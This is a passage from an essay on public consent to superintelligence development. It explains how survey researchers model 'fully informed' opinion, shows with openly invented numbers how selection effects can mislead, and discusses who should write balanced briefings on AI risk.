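log-odds of opposing = *a* + *bK* + *cX* + *d*(*K* × *X*)

Here *K* is a person's score on the knowledge test, from 0 to 1, and *X* stands for the other characteristics. The last term allows the effect of knowledge to differ between kinds of people. For example, knowledge might make rich people more favourable to a policy and poor people less so. The researcher then sets *K* to 1 for every respondent, leaves *X* as it is, and calculates each person's probability of opposing the policy. The average of these probabilities is the modelled informed opinion.

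Bartels estimated that incumbent presidents had done almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters. Althaus found that correcting for gaps in people's information often moved opinion on policy by several points, in a liberal direction on some social questions and toward less government intervention on some economic ones. The economic shift might encourage a defender of the consent claim who expects an informed public to want fewer restrictions on AI.

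An example with invented numbers and no other characteristics shows what the method does. Suppose that a survey asks whether people oppose developing superintelligence and sorts them by how much they know:

| Knowledge of AI | Share of the public (%) | Opposed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 70 |
| Middle | 40 | 62 |
| High | 20 | 50 |

Observed opposition is 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 62 + 0.2 × 50, or 62.8 percent. If everyone had the top group's knowledge and shared its opinions, opposition would be 50 percent. A defender of the consent claim could attribute nearly 13 points of the opposition to ignorance, but an informed public would still be only evenly split.

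The same numbers could arise if knowledge had no effect on opposition and the people who become knowledgeable were already less likely to oppose superintelligence. Suppose that 30 percent of technology enthusiasts and 70 percent of everyone else oppose it, however much they know. Enthusiasts enjoy reading about AI, so they make up none of the low-knowledge group, a fifth of the middle group and half of the high group. Opposition in the three groups is then 70, 62 and 50 percent, as in the table. But if everyone were taught up to the highest level of knowledge, nobody would change sides, and overall opposition would stay at 62.8 percent.

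Adding characteristics to the equation solves this problem only if the survey has measured the ones that matter. In this example, a researcher who asked about enthusiasm for technology could compare enthusiasts with each other and would correctly find that knowledge makes no difference. But in reality, learning about AI may make some people enthusiastic, and holding enthusiasm constant would then hide part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Researchers can avoid these problems by briefing a random half of the sample and comparing its opinions with those of the other half.

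No one appears to have published a full model of this kind for AI, but the Future of Life Institute's quiz allows a crude one. If everyone had answered like the top scorers, support for holding back superhuman AI would have been 72 percent instead of 64. This shift is in the opposite direction to the one in the invented numbers, but the same objection about who becomes knowledgeable applies.

Even a perfect model could not estimate what people would think if they were as well informed as the consent claim requires. A researcher can estimate views only up to the highest level of knowledge that someone in the survey has reached, and only on the subjects the quiz covered. The best-informed members of the public may know what today's chatbots can do without knowing how likely specialists think a catastrophe is, or how many people might die because of a delay.

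### Who decides what people should know

These studies disagree about whether knowledge makes people more favourable to AI, but their results vary more with the subject than with the method. People became more supportive after learning how public authorities might use AI, and more worried after learning about catastrophic risk. Experts expect large benefits but still want regulation. One person could hold all these views, and most of them have little to do with whether that person would accept a 5 percent chance of extinction. The findings about catastrophic risk are the most relevant to that question, but in those studies somebody worried about the danger usually chose the information.

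A fair briefing on superintelligence would have to include facts that each side would rather leave out. Bostrom would want people to know how many people might die because of a delay, and Häggström would want them to know how high Amodei puts the risk of disaster. People would also need to know whether waiting ten years would make the technology safer and whether ordinary medicine could slow ageing in that time. Specialists disagree on both points. A briefing can report the disagreement, but its writers must still decide how much space to give the view that the risk is negligible.

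Whoever organizes the exercise influences these decisions. The citizens' assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would be independent of both the AI companies and national governments, which rules out the organizers with the most to gain. That independence would not make the organizers neutral. Landemore and Tang already describe a slower pace as better for everyone in their essay, and a defender could fairly ask who else gets to choose the witnesses.

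The Maryland surveys deal with this by having both sides review one text. A stricter test would randomly assign people to read one of two briefings, one written by AI developers and the other by critics, each with a reply from the opposing side. If most people accepted the risk even after reading the critics' briefing, that would be good evidence that the public would consent if informed. If most refused even after reading the developers' briefing, that would be strong evidence against the claim. But if most readers of the developers' briefing accepted the risk and most readers of the critics' briefing refused, the answer would depend on who wrote the briefing, and a company could claim that informed people would agree only if it specified whose information it meant.
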